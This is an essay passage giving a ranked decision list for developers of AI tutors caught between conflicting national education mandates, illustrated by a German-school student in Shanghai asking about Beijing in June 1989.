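1. Does a written rule bind this product? If it is only a draft, a recommendation or an official's phone call, the developer shouldn't change what children learn because of it.
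2. Does the rule protect learners without dictating what they learn? If so, the developer should follow it, and consider doing so everywhere.
3. Can one accurate answer satisfy this mandate and all the others? If so, the tutor should give that answer.
4. Can a local version comply without hiding settled facts or demeaning any pupil? If so, the developer should localise, and test whether the change affects users elsewhere.
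5. Can the tutor openly say that it can't discuss the subject? If so, it should do that, while the developer challenges the rule.
6. Can the developer leave out the whole subject and still offer something useful? If so, it should sell a narrower tutor.
7. If none of these works, the developer should stay out of the market or leave it.

The options that harm pupils least are near the top of the list. Question 4 needs the most judgment, because the developer has to decide which facts are settled. On open questions, the developer should defer more readily to a government whose citizens can change the mandate.

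Suppose a sixteen-year-old preparing for her history exam at a German school in Shanghai asks the school's AI tutor what happened in Beijing in June 1989. The school may be exempt from the Chinese measures, but the commercial model behind its tutor probably isn't. The mandate restricts content, so question 2 doesn't help. No single answer satisfies both the Chinese rule and the German duty to teach objectively, and localisation doesn't help because both requirements apply to the same student.

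Question 5 offers a partial solution. The German duty applies to the school, and a teacher can fulfil it without the tutor. The tutor could therefore say that it can't discuss the subject and suggest that the student ask her history teacher, as long as Chinese law leaves the teacher free to answer. But Chinese regulators may object, because their standard also limits refusals.

If they do, the developer should offer the school a tutor for mathematics, science and languages only. The girl would get less help with history than a pupil in Munich, and the school would have to explain why. If the school still wanted a history tutor and would accept the Party's account of 1989, the developer should turn down that part of the contract.
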